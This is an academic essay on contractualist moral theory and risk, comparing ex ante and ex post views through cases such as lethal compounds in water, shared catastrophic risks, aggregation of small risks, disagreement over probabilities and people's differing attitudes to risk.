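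The compensation has to be close to complete. If losing an arm is a loss of 2 for Jeb and giving up flying would be a loss of 0.1 for a passenger, the airlines must compensate for at least 95 per cent of Jeb's loss. Ex post contractualists can explain directly why Jeb should receive a large sum, since the flights would be wrong without it. The ex ante explanation depends on how much insurance costs and how useful money is to the injured.

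Endörfer limits this permission. Payment does not excuse conduct like firing the gun at a stranger's legs. The people who would have to pay can also complain, and if there are few of them or the injuries are very expensive, they may be better off if nobody flies. More importantly, no sum of money can compensate a person for their own death. He allows planes that may kill someone only if the chance of a death is low enough, or if grounding them would lead to more deaths. Otherwise he accepts a strict rule, under which perhaps planes should avoid residential areas and cities should not permit buildings whose construction will foreseeably kill a worker.

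Ashford's objection that contractualism is too demanding therefore still applies to the ex post view when the harm is death. Endörfer replies that a theory may be very demanding if there is good reason for it, and that preventing foreseeable and irreversible harm is a good reason. He is right that being demanding does not refute a theory. But ex post contractualists most need a way to permit good policies in the cases of the vaccine and the compound in the water, which kill people, and compensation does not provide one.

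When a policy kills some people, the survivors can pay the bereaved, who may have lost an income and a parent's care as well as someone they loved. This meets the relatives' own complaints but not the dead person's. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues more generally that compensation can correct an unfair risk when the harm is reversible but cannot when it is irreversible, so society has a collective responsibility to regulate irreversible risks fairly in advance.

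Compensation also depends on most people escaping the harm. The town can support ten blind residents at a cost of $50 per townsperson because nearly everyone else can still see and work. If the compound instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of blinding the entire town, each resident's risk would be the same, but compensation would cost $50 billion and all the residents who had to pay it would be blind. Outsiders might help the town, but if a policy kills everyone everywhere, nobody remains to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation the government owes people for the risk has to come beforehand.

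## Risks that kill everyone or no one

Suppose the compound for a town's aching joints has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 100,000 residents at once, instead of a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each one. Each resident's risk and the expected ten deaths are unchanged, but the council can now be 99.99 per cent sure that nobody will die. Ex ante contractualists treat the two compounds alike. Ex post contractualists may not, and some versions of their view make the compound that could kill everyone easier to justify.

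### Guns and Gas

To isolate the effect of a shared fate, Steuwer adds two more ways of stopping the comet that threatens the Midwest. In the earlier case, Wheel, a giant roulette wheel is sure to kill exactly one of California's forty million people. In Guns, an automated weapons system shoots down the comet but also points a gun at every Californian, and each gun independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. In Gas, the government releases a gas that will almost certainly do no harm but has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state. In all three cases, the alternative is to let Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg.

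To find the ex post complaints, Steuwer ranks the Californians in each possible outcome by how badly the policy harms them, using some rule to break ties. "The worst-off Californian" is whoever ranks first, and in Guns different people fill this position in different outcomes. Steuwer calls such a position a statistical person. Its risk is the total probability of the outcomes in which the person filling it dies.

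| | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to each named Californian | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Risk to the worst-off Californian | 1 | 0.63 | 1 in 40 million |
| Risk to the second worst-off | 0 | 0.26 | 1 in 40 million |
| Risk to the third worst-off | 0 | 0.08 | 1 in 40 million |
| Risk to the best-off | 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 40 million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

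The worst-off position's risk is the chance that at least one person dies, the second-worst position's risk is the chance that at least two die, and so on. The risks of all forty million positions always add up to the expected number of deaths. That number is one in all three cases, so the cases differ only in how they spread it over the ranking.

An ex post contractualist who discounts multiplies the loss in each position by its probability. If a death counts as a loss of 10 and Bob's leg as a loss of 2, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 10 in Wheel, 6.3 in Guns and 0.00000025 in Gas. The first two complaints are greater than Bob's, so the government must let him lose his leg in Wheel and Guns, but it may release the gas in Gas. An ex ante contractualist puts every Californian's complaint at 0.00000025 in all three cases.

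The two views give the same figure in Gas because no Californian can fare worse than any other. The ex ante view measures the risk to a particular person, such as Charlotte Williams, while the ex post view measures the risk to whoever does worst. These risks are equal because if the gas turns toxic, Charlotte dies along with everyone else. The forty million Californians are in effect in the same position as Clara, the lone patient whose guardian may gamble for her sake. Likewise, on either view, the strongest complaint against the compound that may poison the whole town has a strength of 0.0009, and the complaint against doing nothing has a strength of about 1.

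Some of the main arguments against the ex ante view also do not apply here. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if we would choose an option in every possible state with full information, we should choose it now. But a fully informed council would add the compound if it were harmless and leave it out if it were lethal, so their principle supports neither option. It also makes no difference whether we identify people by name or as "the resident who does worst", since the prospect is the same under every description.

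The agreement depends on discounting. Zameska describes ex post contractualism as counting the full value of an outcome, however improbable. On that version, a victim of the gas has a complaint of 10, and the government must sacrifice Bob's leg to avoid a 1 in 40 million chance that anyone dies. The council must also leave the water alone, and Clara's guardian must choose the safe vaccine, even though Clara is the only patient. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the need for discounting with a flight path over a small island, where there is a slight chance that a plane will crash and kill an islander. Without discounting, the islander's complaint would rule out the route however slight that chance was, because no passenger's convenience is worth a life.

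### Full weight only for foreseeable deaths

Some ex post contractualists try to avoid this result by giving full weight only to foreseeable harms. A harm passes Endörfer's first test of foreseeability if each of *n* people has a roughly 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and passes the second if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. In Gas, death passes the first test but fails the second, because the chance that anybody will die is only 1 in 40 million. Since the ex post view is about actual victims, its defenders should surely prefer the second test, which is based on the chance that there will be a victim.

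They must then decide how to treat harms that fail the test. Reibetanz Moreau discounts them by each person's own chance of suffering them. This gives the same verdict in Gas as discounting by position. But in Guns it makes the strongest complaint 0.00000025 instead of 6.3, even though a death is more likely than not.

The verdict then jumps when a harm is not quite guaranteed, as it does with the field that only probably contains a mine. Steuwer gives the example of a coin toss that will benefit one person and harm another. It would be absurd for the toss to become permissible merely because the coin might land on its edge and harm no one. Moving the threshold from certainty to 90 or 50 per cent would only move the jump. Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should discount by position because doing so avoids the jump.

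### Equal treatment for equal expected deaths

Steuwer argues that they should also want to accept a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. If two policies have the same expected number of deaths and differ only in how the deaths are spread over the possible outcomes, we should treat them alike. This is because a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether nobody else dies or millions do. The chance in Guns that nobody will die should therefore balance the chance that several people will.

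Ex post contractualists cannot hold both principles. Equal treatment requires us to treat Gas like Wheel, so if the wheel is impermissible, the gas must be too. But if we discount complaints by position, the strongest complaint against the gas is trivial. To forbid the gas, we would have to add up forty million trivial complaints, as a utilitarian adds up football viewers' annoyance until it outweighs Jones's agony in the transmitter room. Steuwer considers multiplying each complaint by the number of people who share it, which brings the total in Gas to 10, but it would also let the viewers outweigh Jones.

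An ex post contractualist might reply that a small risk of death differs in kind from missing some football, so only the risks may be added together and weighed against a serious harm. Steuwer points out that ex ante contractualists could say the same about the Californians' risks in Wheel, which would leave less reason to adopt the ex post view.

The reply also fails to secure equal treatment. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of a match is as bad for a viewer as a 1 in 40 million risk of death. We should surely spare a million viewers this loss rather than spare one person that risk, so the viewers' complaints must add up when weighed against only small risks. With enough viewers, these complaints would outweigh all the risks in Gas, which amount to one expected death, but they could never outweigh the complaint of one identified person who was certain to die.

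Steuwer also compares this with a case from Frances Kamm, in which we can save either of two dying people, and saving one of them would also let us cure somebody's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not determine whom we save. Steuwer thinks the same is true if saving one of them involves calling an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If small risks of death were never trivial, we would have to save the other person because of that chance.

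He concludes that ex post contractualists must permit the gas and give up equal treatment. The first victim of a policy then counts for more than any further victim, and the ex post view is itself biased against statistical lives, a charge its defenders usually make against the ex ante view.

This is awkward for ex post contractualists, but perhaps less so than Steuwer suggests. A contractualist who bans aggregation isn't committed to treating policies according to their expected deaths. If the roulette wheel drops ten balls instead of one, the expected deaths increase tenfold but the strongest complaint stays at 10. Ex post contractualists also discount complaints in Gas because there will probably be no victim at all, whereas what they object to is discounting a victim's complaint merely because nobody knows who she will be.

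The legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues that policies with equal expected deaths should not always be treated alike. Suppose one option is sure to kill exactly one person, while another has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 50 per cent chance of killing one and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Tadros would choose the gamble, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations in which someone is certain to be harmed. He denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, since the victims are separate people and nobody suffers a double loss.

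Discounting by position supports his choice, because the worst-off person's risk is 100 per cent in one case and 75 per cent in the other. Steuwer replies that respect for separate persons supports the opposite choice. The second victim loses as much as if she had died alone, so the other death is no reason to give hers less weight. This reply is strong if we are asking how bad the deaths are, but weaker if we are comparing single complaints, because the second victim's complaint is no stronger than the first victim's.

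Tadros's reasoning seems to favour shared risks in general. Suppose a village of a hundred people must choose between the certain death of one villager, not yet determined, and a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies. Each villager has the same chance of dying either way. If we have a special reason to avoid harm that is certain to occur, the village should accept the shared risk. Someone who cares about the village's survival might prefer the single death, but Scanlon excludes that reason because no villager would be objecting on her own behalf.

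### Gun and Box

Zameska also rejects equal treatment, but for a reason unrelated to how many people die together. Firing the revolver, with one round in six chambers, and destroying the box that may contain somebody both have an expected death toll of one sixth. Under equal treatment, we could therefore toss a coin between them or pick whichever we like.

Zameska argues for destroying the box by considering both possibilities, that it is full and that it is empty. If it is full, a person on each side has the same thing at stake, so either choice is justifiable. If it is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person for nobody's sake. We could then defend the shot only by appealing to a position that nobody occupies, and contractualists owe justification to people, not positions. Destroying the box is therefore better if the box is empty and no worse if it is full.

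The claim about the full box is the weak point, because destroying a full box is sure to kill the person inside, while the gun has only a 1 in 6 chance of killing anyone. Zameska can treat the two as equal only by ignoring how likely each death is. We could also start with the gun and reach the opposite conclusion. Five times out of six the chamber is empty and the gun will not harm the person in front of it, so destroying the box would endanger its possible occupant for no one's benefit. Zameska can answer that the person in front of the gun exists and is owed a justification even if the chamber is empty. But on the ex post view complaints depend on how people fare, and it is hard to see what complaint someone has against a shot that does him no harm.

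The argument has a disturbing result when the box may contain many people. Zameska considers a variant with a 1 in 6 chance that a hundred people are inside. Destroying the box is then an all-or-nothing risk with about 17 expected deaths, yet the argument still seems to require it to spare one person a 1 in 6 chance of death. Zameska admits that this seems extremely implausible but attributes it to the ban on aggregation, which produces similar results in cases without risk.

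Zameska tentatively suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that somebody occupies the relevant position. The complaint about the box would then count for one sixth of a death, and the complaint about the gun for a whole death. The result in Gas depends on how we describe the position. Almost certainly, nobody will be "a person whom the gas kills", so that complaint is trivial. But somebody will certainly be "a person exposed to the gas", just as somebody is certainly standing in front of the revolver, so that complaint has its full weight. The comparison with the revolver favours the second description, which could once again let the islander veto the flight path.

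### When nobody ends up worse off than anyone else

Work in welfare economics also supports the idea that expected welfare is decisive when everyone shares the same fate. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) looks for a way to rank policies that can give weight to inequality without making a society more cautious than its members when no inequality is at stake. He proposes that if each possible outcome would leave everyone equally well off, so that the population is like one person taking a risk, we should choose the policy with the higher expected welfare.

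He combines this with the principle of dominance, which says that a policy at least as good as another in every possible outcome is at least as good overall. Together they give the method that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey later used for their combined measure. Dominance lets us replace the distribution of welfare in each outcome with the equal level that would be just as good. Since everyone is then equally well off within each outcome, we choose the policy with the highest expected level.

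Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 9.5 for certain, or take a gamble that gives each an even chance of 16 or 4. Under the gamble, each person's expected welfare is 10. To give priority to the worse off, we can find the equal level by averaging the square roots of their welfare and squaring the result.

| Gamble | Equal level if the coin lands heads | Equal level if it lands tails | Average | Better than a sure 9.5? |
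| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both get 16 or both get 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| One gets 16 and the other gets 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | No |

Each person has the same prospects in both gambles. Concern about inequality makes a difference only when one person's good luck is the other's bad luck. By contrast, if we added up the square roots and took their expected value, we would reject both gambles. Fleurbaey thinks it is hard to justify overriding people's interests when nobody will be worse off than anyone else.

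One might object that a society should do almost anything to avoid catastrophes. Fleurbaey suspects that this objection comes from concern for later generations, whose existence may depend on the survival of this one. His method is supposed to include everyone whose welfare is at stake, including future people. He also notes that avoiding catastrophes as a policy would concentrate risks on a few people, which is unfair to them.

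Fleurbaey's result covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because it requires equal outcomes. If the gas turns toxic, Californians die and other Americans live, so the outcome is very unequal unless we ignore everyone outside the state. Even a disaster that killed everyone would kill some people at 5 and others at 90, after very different lives. A contractualist who compares only what people stand to lose does not need equal outcomes in Fleurbaey's sense. But if being badly off strengthens a complaint, the five-year-old may have a stronger complaint than the ninety-year-old, although both face the same risk.

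### A risk of both kinds

Many dangerous policies could fail in more than one way. Suppose a policy would raise everyone's welfare from 9 to 10 but has a 5 per cent chance of killing the whole population and a 20 per cent chance of killing 1 per cent of it, chosen at random. The two disasters cannot both happen.

| | Risk to each person | Risk to the worst-off position | Expected deaths per million people |
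| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance that all die | 5% | 5% | 50,000 |
| 20% chance that 1% die | 0.2% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Both together | 5.2% | 25% | 52,000 |

If the disasters were independent and could both occur, the combined figures would be only slightly lower, at 5.19 and 24 per cent.

On the ex ante view, each person has a complaint of about 0.47 against the policy (5.2 per cent of a loss of 9) and about 0.95 against forgoing it, so the policy is permissible. Everyone's expected welfare rises to 9.48. If we discount by position, the complaint against the policy is 2.25 (25 per cent of 9), so the policy is impermissible. Without the smaller disaster, which accounts for only one expected death in 26, that complaint would be 0.45 and the policy would be permissible on both views.

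A 25 per cent chance of a victim is probably too low to matter on the version that gives full weight only to foreseeable deaths, so only the ex ante complaints remain. The version that never discounts rules the policy out because of a complaint of 9.

On these figures, discounting by position also seems to face a harder problem. Suppose the government can prevent only one of the two disasters. Preventing the smaller one reduces the risk to the worst-off position from 25 to 5 per cent, while preventing the larger one reduces it only to 20. An ex post contractualist who compares single complaints must therefore prevent the smaller disaster, which has a twenty-fifth of the expected deaths, and leave the whole population exposed to a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Every individual would be far safer if the government prevented the larger disaster, with a risk of 0.2 per cent instead of 5. It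 is difficult to believe that the government could justify preventing the smaller one to any of them beforehand.

### Can many small risks add up?

An ex post contractualist could avoid that result by adding up the complaints of everyone exposed to the larger disaster. Ex ante contractualists also face the question of whether complaints may be added up when preventing a shared risk to many people competes with saving a few.

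In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that they may not. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that chance. The research would save fifty lives in expectation, and the treatment would save ten.

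On the ex ante view, each patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as a citizen's. If the citizens' risks were independent, an ex post contractualist could still favour the research, because Arthur could expect about a hundred citizens to die without it and about fifty with it. But in this case either all the citizens die or none do. There is a 99.99995 per cent chance that the research will make no difference to anyone, so Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die because other people would have died instead. Discounting by position makes each citizen's complaint as small as it is on the ex ante view, so a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must treat the patients.

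Curran argues that partial aggregation leads to the same conclusion. She adapts a test from Voorhoeve, on which a weaker complaint is close enough to a stronger one to count against it only if a person may let someone else bear the greater burden to avoid bearing the lesser one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing would expose him to a very small risk of death, but it would be wrong of him not to help. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the test, just as headaches do.

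She considers the reply that we should ask whether a complaint concerns death before discounting it. This would let the citizens' complaints add up, but a lone islander's remote risk of death would also override the complaints of every passenger who wanted a shorter flight. She also answers the objection that some threats are much more likely than one in a million. The complaints are weak because Arthur can reduce the risk only slightly, however large it was to begin with. Her argument therefore doesn't apply to an intervention that would remove a 5 per cent risk of death for everyone.

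*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case. We can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk prevents 800 deaths in expectation. Francis notes that the most common ex ante and ex post views would both save the Texans, though Otsuka might not, since he sometimes treats the expected number of victims as what matters.

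The argument begins with a lottery that will kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random unless we stop it, but stopping it means letting one Californian die. Francis thinks we should obviously stop the lottery, and that each New Yorker's complaint must therefore count, even though her risk of death is only 1 in 10,000. Whether her complaint counts should not depend on who else could be saved along with her. It must therefore still count if she faces the same risk but either all eight million die or none do. Small risks of death can then be added together and weighed against a certain death, and with these numbers we should save the New Yorkers.

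Francis distinguishes different senses of a complaint's strength, so that small risks of death can count for this much without also excluding lesser complaints, as they might seem to in the case of the islander. Whether a complaint may count at all depends on how badly the person would fare if things went wrong. How much it adds to the total, and whether it can exclude weaker complaints, depends on the person's expected loss. A citizen's small risk of death may therefore count against a patient's certain death, but one islander's small risk cannot exclude the passengers' convenience.

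This also gives Francis an answer to the case of Harry. Harry must cross the road because the child's much greater risk would outweigh his small one even if his complaint counted. To test whether small risks add up, we need a case with many people in his position. If saving the child put a million bystanders at an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about ten would die, and few people would think the rescue was required.

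Francis's view implies that if one randomly chosen Californian will die unless we let enough Texans have migraines, we should prevent the migraines. Many contractualists will find this unacceptable, and Joe Horton thinks no acceptable form of partial aggregation can imply it. Francis replies with a rough calculation about the in-flight entertainment industry. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and if the industry causes pollution in proportion to its share of the world economy, it is responsible for between 100 and 330 deaths a year. It is not obvious that we should shut the industry down, though doing so would be much more plausible if it killed a few people we could name.

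The disagreement with Curran is largely about the New York lottery. An ex ante contractualist who is willing to let 800 unknown people die to save one known person can resist Francis's argument at the start. An ex post contractualist can agree about the lottery, where there will certainly be victims, but deny that this implies anything about a shared risk, where there will probably be none. This contractualist must then explain why a New Yorker's complaint is weaker when she and her neighbours would either all die or all survive, even though her own risk is the same.

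An ex ante contractualist doesn't have to settle this dispute to compare doing nothing with a policy that improves everyone's prospects. On Francis's view, nobody has a complaint against such a policy as a whole, so there are no complaints to add up. The dispute matters when the policy needs safeguards that would burden some people. If a safeguard would reduce a shared risk of death by one in two million for each of 100 million people, but funding it would leave ten patients without treatment, Curran would treat the patients and Francis would fund the safeguard.

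## Better off in expectation by whose odds and whose attitude to risk?

To say that a policy improves someone's prospects, we have to assign a probability to the harm it might do. The town with aching joints was an easy case because everyone knew that the compound would kill one drinker in 10,000. In other cases people often disagree about the odds, and even when they agree, some will take a gamble that others would refuse.

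### Ann and Ben

Suppose a policy will either benefit both Ann and Ben or kill them both. If it goes well, Ann will gain 1,000 units of welfare and Ben will gain 10. If it kills them, each will lose 40. Ann thinks the risk of death is 50 per cent, while Ben thinks it is 5 per cent. If the risk is *p*, a person's expected gain is (1 − *p*) times their gain if the policy goes well, minus *p* times 40.

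| Risk of death | Ann's expected gain | Ben's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (Ben's estimate) | 948 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 792 | 0 |
| 50% (Ann's estimate) | 480 | −15 |

Each of them gains by their own estimate, so both favour the policy. But Ben loses in expectation if the risk is above 20 per cent, as Ann thinks it is.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected that economists count any unanimous preference as decisive, even when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He imagined a plan to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it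 to make life only a little more convenient. Mongin thought that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight.

In a simpler example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote to require a two-thirds majority. Each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it, but they can't both be right. Ann and Ben's agreement is less fragile, since both would gain at any risk below 20 per cent.

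Mongin considered counting unanimity only when people agree on which events are more likely and which outcomes are better, but this restriction would not protect Ben. If Ann lowered her estimate of the risk of death to 49 per cent, she and Ben would agree that survival was more likely than death, and they already rank the outcomes in the same order, but by her estimate he would still lose in expectation. Contractualists need to know how large the risk is, because the strength of a complaint depends on it.

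Mongin also thought that unanimity could be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, and the other group does the reverse, but both think the good outweighs the bad. Mongin argued that a planner would have to decide which group's reasons were right. Contractualists can resist this, because they ask whether each person has reason to accept the policy, and different people may have different reasons. They would find it much harder to defend justifying a policy to Ann using a risk of 50 per cent and to Ben using a risk of 5 per cent when both face the same risk.

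### Whose estimate counts?

We shouldn't always rely on Ben's own estimate of the risk. If he puts it at 5 per cent but the government believes it is 30, the government can't honestly justify the policy to him by saying that it is a good bet at 5. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made a similar point about Bill's guardian, who asks for the risky medicine only because he is mistaken about the odds. The justification would be even worse if Ben had taken his figure from the advertising of a company that profits from the policy. Relying on people's own estimates would also give an enormous complaint to a resident who was convinced, against all the evidence, that the compound in the water would kill him.

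The decision-maker's estimate has no special authority either. A minister may sincerely believe that the risk is 5 per cent because she hasn't read the reports that put it at 30. Ben can reasonably object to her imposing the risk on him without reading them.

Using the best available evidence, as Frick does, is more plausible. Ben's judgment then settles how much he stands to gain or lose, but not how toxic a chemical is. Calculating everyone's prospects with the same probabilities also avoids an old problem for planners who try to respect everyone's beliefs. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) explains, economists proved decades ago that a planner can't generally combine different people's probabilities and values into one consistent set and also respect every unanimous preference, unless one person's views dictate the result. The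 article proves that a similar difficulty remains even if the planner can take account of people's beliefs more flexibly.

The best available evidence may be better than any individual's evidence. Suppose a compound is lethal if a town has both lead pipes and acidic water, but not otherwise. A plumber knows that the pipes are lead but gives the water only a 10 per cent chance of being acidic. A chemist knows that the water is acidic but gives the pipes only a 10 per cent chance of being lead. Both put the risk at 10 per cent, and if each has the same stakes as Ben, each expects to gain 5. Their values and estimates agree, but a council with both pieces of information would know that the compound was certain to kill them.

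Mongin made this point with an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think that probably only one white ball was drawn in total. If both say this, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two. The error disappears if the two people exchange estimates. The chemist would learn that the pipes were lead as soon as the plumber said "10 per cent", because a plumber who had found copper pipes would have said "zero".

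The evidence doesn't always support a single probability. Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, describes two people, Asa and Bea, who have the same evidence about whether the stock market will rise. Asa puts the chance at 50 per cent and Bea at 25, because they started from different assumptions, and he thinks both can be rational. He suggests that someone choosing for them should use probabilities that are justifiable to each, perhaps a combination of theirs. If everyone affected agrees on a reasonable estimate that accounts for all the evidence, the decision-maker should use it instead of her own.

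When people disagree about a risk, the way we combine their estimates can change the verdict. The ordinary average of Ann's and Ben's figures is 27.5 per cent, at which Ben loses 3.75 in expectation. We could instead take a geometric average by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to one. That gives a risk of about 18.7 per cent, at which Ben gains about 0.7 in expectation.

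*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that geometric averaging avoids errors that arise when people have different information. Applied to every combination of pipes and water, it implies that the plumber and the chemist will certainly die, whereas ordinary averaging leaves their risk of death at 10 per cent. But this argument for geometric averaging doesn't apply when people disagree for other reasons, as Asa and Bea do.

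*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone accepts the same range of estimates. If the evidence supports any figure from 5 to 50 per cent, a government can't truthfully tell Ben that the policy improves his prospects. Steuwer's appeal to objective chances doesn't help, because Ann and Ben may disagree about what those chances are.

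A cautious rule would call a policy better for everyone only if it is better for each person on every reasonable estimate. Ann's and Ben's policy would fail this test, but that wouldn't show that the policy was wrong. Even at a risk of 50 per cent, the strongest complaint against it is 20 (half of 40), while Ann has a complaint of 500 against forgoing it, so an ex ante contractualist would still permit it. But the government would have to justify the policy to Ben by telling him that it was exposing him to a bad bet because Ann had so much to gain, rather than that the policy was good for him.

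### Refusing a good bet

Even if everyone agrees on the odds, a cautious person may turn down a gamble with higher expected welfare than the safe option. Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Every year is equally valuable to her. The second treatment shortens her life by only 1.8 years in expectation, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks either choice seems rational.

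Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains such choices by adding a person's attitude to risk to the usual calculation. To value a gamble with two outcomes, we start with the value of the worse one and add the improvement the better one would bring, multiplied by a weight that depends on the better outcome's probability. Someone neutral about risk uses the probability itself as the weight, while a cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the probability.

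A patient who squares the probability of avoiding the loss gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.81. She values the second treatment at −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 years, which is worse than losing two years for certain. She knows the odds and wants as much life as possible, but Buchak argues that neither fact determines how much she should care about the worst result compared with the best. Telling her that the second treatment loses her fewer years on average would be little comfort, because she will take it only once.

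The problem doesn't arise in Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's cases, because the utilities in those cases already include any reasonable caution. If we instead measure welfare in years of life or by how well a life goes, we have to decide separately how to treat caution.

Caution makes a large difference to someone who, like Ben, stands to gain 10 or lose 40. The last row of the table uses the weighting that Buchak considers close to the limit of reasonable caution, where the worse half of the possible results counts five times as much as the better half. The calculation for other probabilities assumes that the weight is a power of the probability.

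| Attitude to risk | Weight on a 50% chance of the better result | Highest acceptable risk of death | Value of the policy at an 11% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 20% | 4.5 |
| Cautious | 1/4 | 10.6% | −0.4 |
| Close to the limit of reasonable caution | 1/6 | 8.3% | −3.0 |

At a risk of 11 per cent, the policy raises everyone's expected welfare by 4.5, but two of these three people would have reason to refuse it.

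### Scharding on people's differing attitudes

In 2021, the business ethicist Tobey Scharding argued that contractualists had failed to take differences in people's attitudes to risk seriously. They propose limits on how much risk people may impose on one another, but some people are more cautious than those limits assume and could reasonably reject them. This is a serious objection to ex ante contractualists, who claim to justify a risk to each person from that person's own point of view. A cautious resident can say that her expected welfare has gone up but that she reasonably values the gamble at less than its expected welfare.

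Giving each person a veto would bring back gridlock, because the most cautious person could block almost any policy. Thoma reports that Scharding also thinks honouring everyone's attitude to risk is unworkable. Scharding instead proposes working out the population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks that someone with that attitude would accept.

Using an average is workable, but it doesn't answer the original objection. In a population with equal numbers of the three types in the table, the average limit is about 13 per cent. A policy with an 11 per cent risk would pass, although two thirds of the population would have reason to refuse it. The government could tell them only that the policy suited an average person, but contractualists are supposed to justify policies to actual people.

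Contractualists could instead measure each person's complaint by that person's own attitude to risk and then compare complaints one at a time, as they usually do. At a risk of 11 per cent, the most cautious person would lose 3 if the policy went ahead, and a risk-neutral person would lose 4.5 if it didn't. The policy would still be permissible, but the government would have to admit that it was overriding one person's reasonable caution because someone else had more to gain. This method also makes the strong assumption that we can compare such figures between people with different attitudes to risk.

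It also assumes that attitudes to risk deserve deference. Thoma argues that this depends on the kind of attitude. If a patient values safety for its own sake, a doctor who gambles on her behalf deprives her of something she values, even if the gamble succeeds. But if she is cautious only as a way of pursuing a long life, a doctor who takes the gamble is pursuing the same end differently. Thoma compares the second kind of attitude to a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which others have no reason to respect. Caution about one's own death seems a more important part of a person than such a habit, but Thoma points out that a cautious person may still want someone bolder to act for her.

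### Caution by default

A government often doesn't know how cautious people are. Buchak proposes assuming that a person has the most cautious attitude to risk within reason until we learn otherwise. Mogensen's 2022 working paper on respect for others' risk attitudes recounts one of her examples. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain if the muscle is pulled and moderate pain if it is in spasm. Buchak thinks if we don't know the person's attitude to risk, we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

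Buchak thinks people could reasonably blame us for taking too much risk on their behalf, but not for being too cautious. Thoma objects that Buchak's 2017 article does not justify this asymmetry. Contractualists have particular reason to doubt it, since they also count complaints about benefits forgone. If we don't know which attitude Ben has and the risk is 11 per cent, forgoing the policy could be worse for him by 4.5, while going ahead could be worse for him by 3. A default of caution may also be bad for someone whose only chance of a decent life is a gamble.

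Default caution would not change the verdict on the vaccine or the compound. Even with the most cautious weight in the table, a child's 999 in 1,000 chance of full health is worth about 9.97, far more than a life on crutches, which is worth 8. Caution matters much more when the risk is several per cent and the gain is modest. For instance, it would reverse the verdict on a vaccine that failed 19 per cent of the time.

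Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, criticises attempts to extend Buchak's principle from one person to a population, partly in response to Pettigrew. Pettigrew had used the principle to argue that utilitarians should prefer human extinction to survival, because a long future might contain vast suffering and a sufficiently cautious utilitarian would avoid that gamble. He meant the argument to cast doubt on setting priorities by such calculations.

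Mogensen objects that if we are cautious because we must justify risks to each person, we must apply each person's attitude to risk to her own prospects, not to the total. In an example from the working paper, Afryea and Beom-seok can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or we can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Both weight chances by the square of the probability, so each values the toss at 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. But the toss raises the total from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so a utilitarian who applies their caution to the total sees no risk and tosses the coin, although both would rather not.

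In reply, Pettigrew argues that we have to justify to people only the attitude to risk we use, not the choice itself. A utilitarian can tell Afryea and Beom-seok that he adopted their attitude but was pursuing the total rather than either one's share. Mogensen answers that this shows no respect for their caution. In this example he is clearly right, because the utilitarian would have tossed the coin whatever their attitude had been.

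Contractualists can accept Mogensen's criticism, since they already consider each person's prospects separately. But in the same example, the toss gives each person an expected welfare of 5.5, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it, even though both people have reason to refuse. Ex ante contractualists must therefore choose whether their principle should use expected welfare or the value each person can reasonably place on the gamble. If justification to each person is what matters, they should use the latter.

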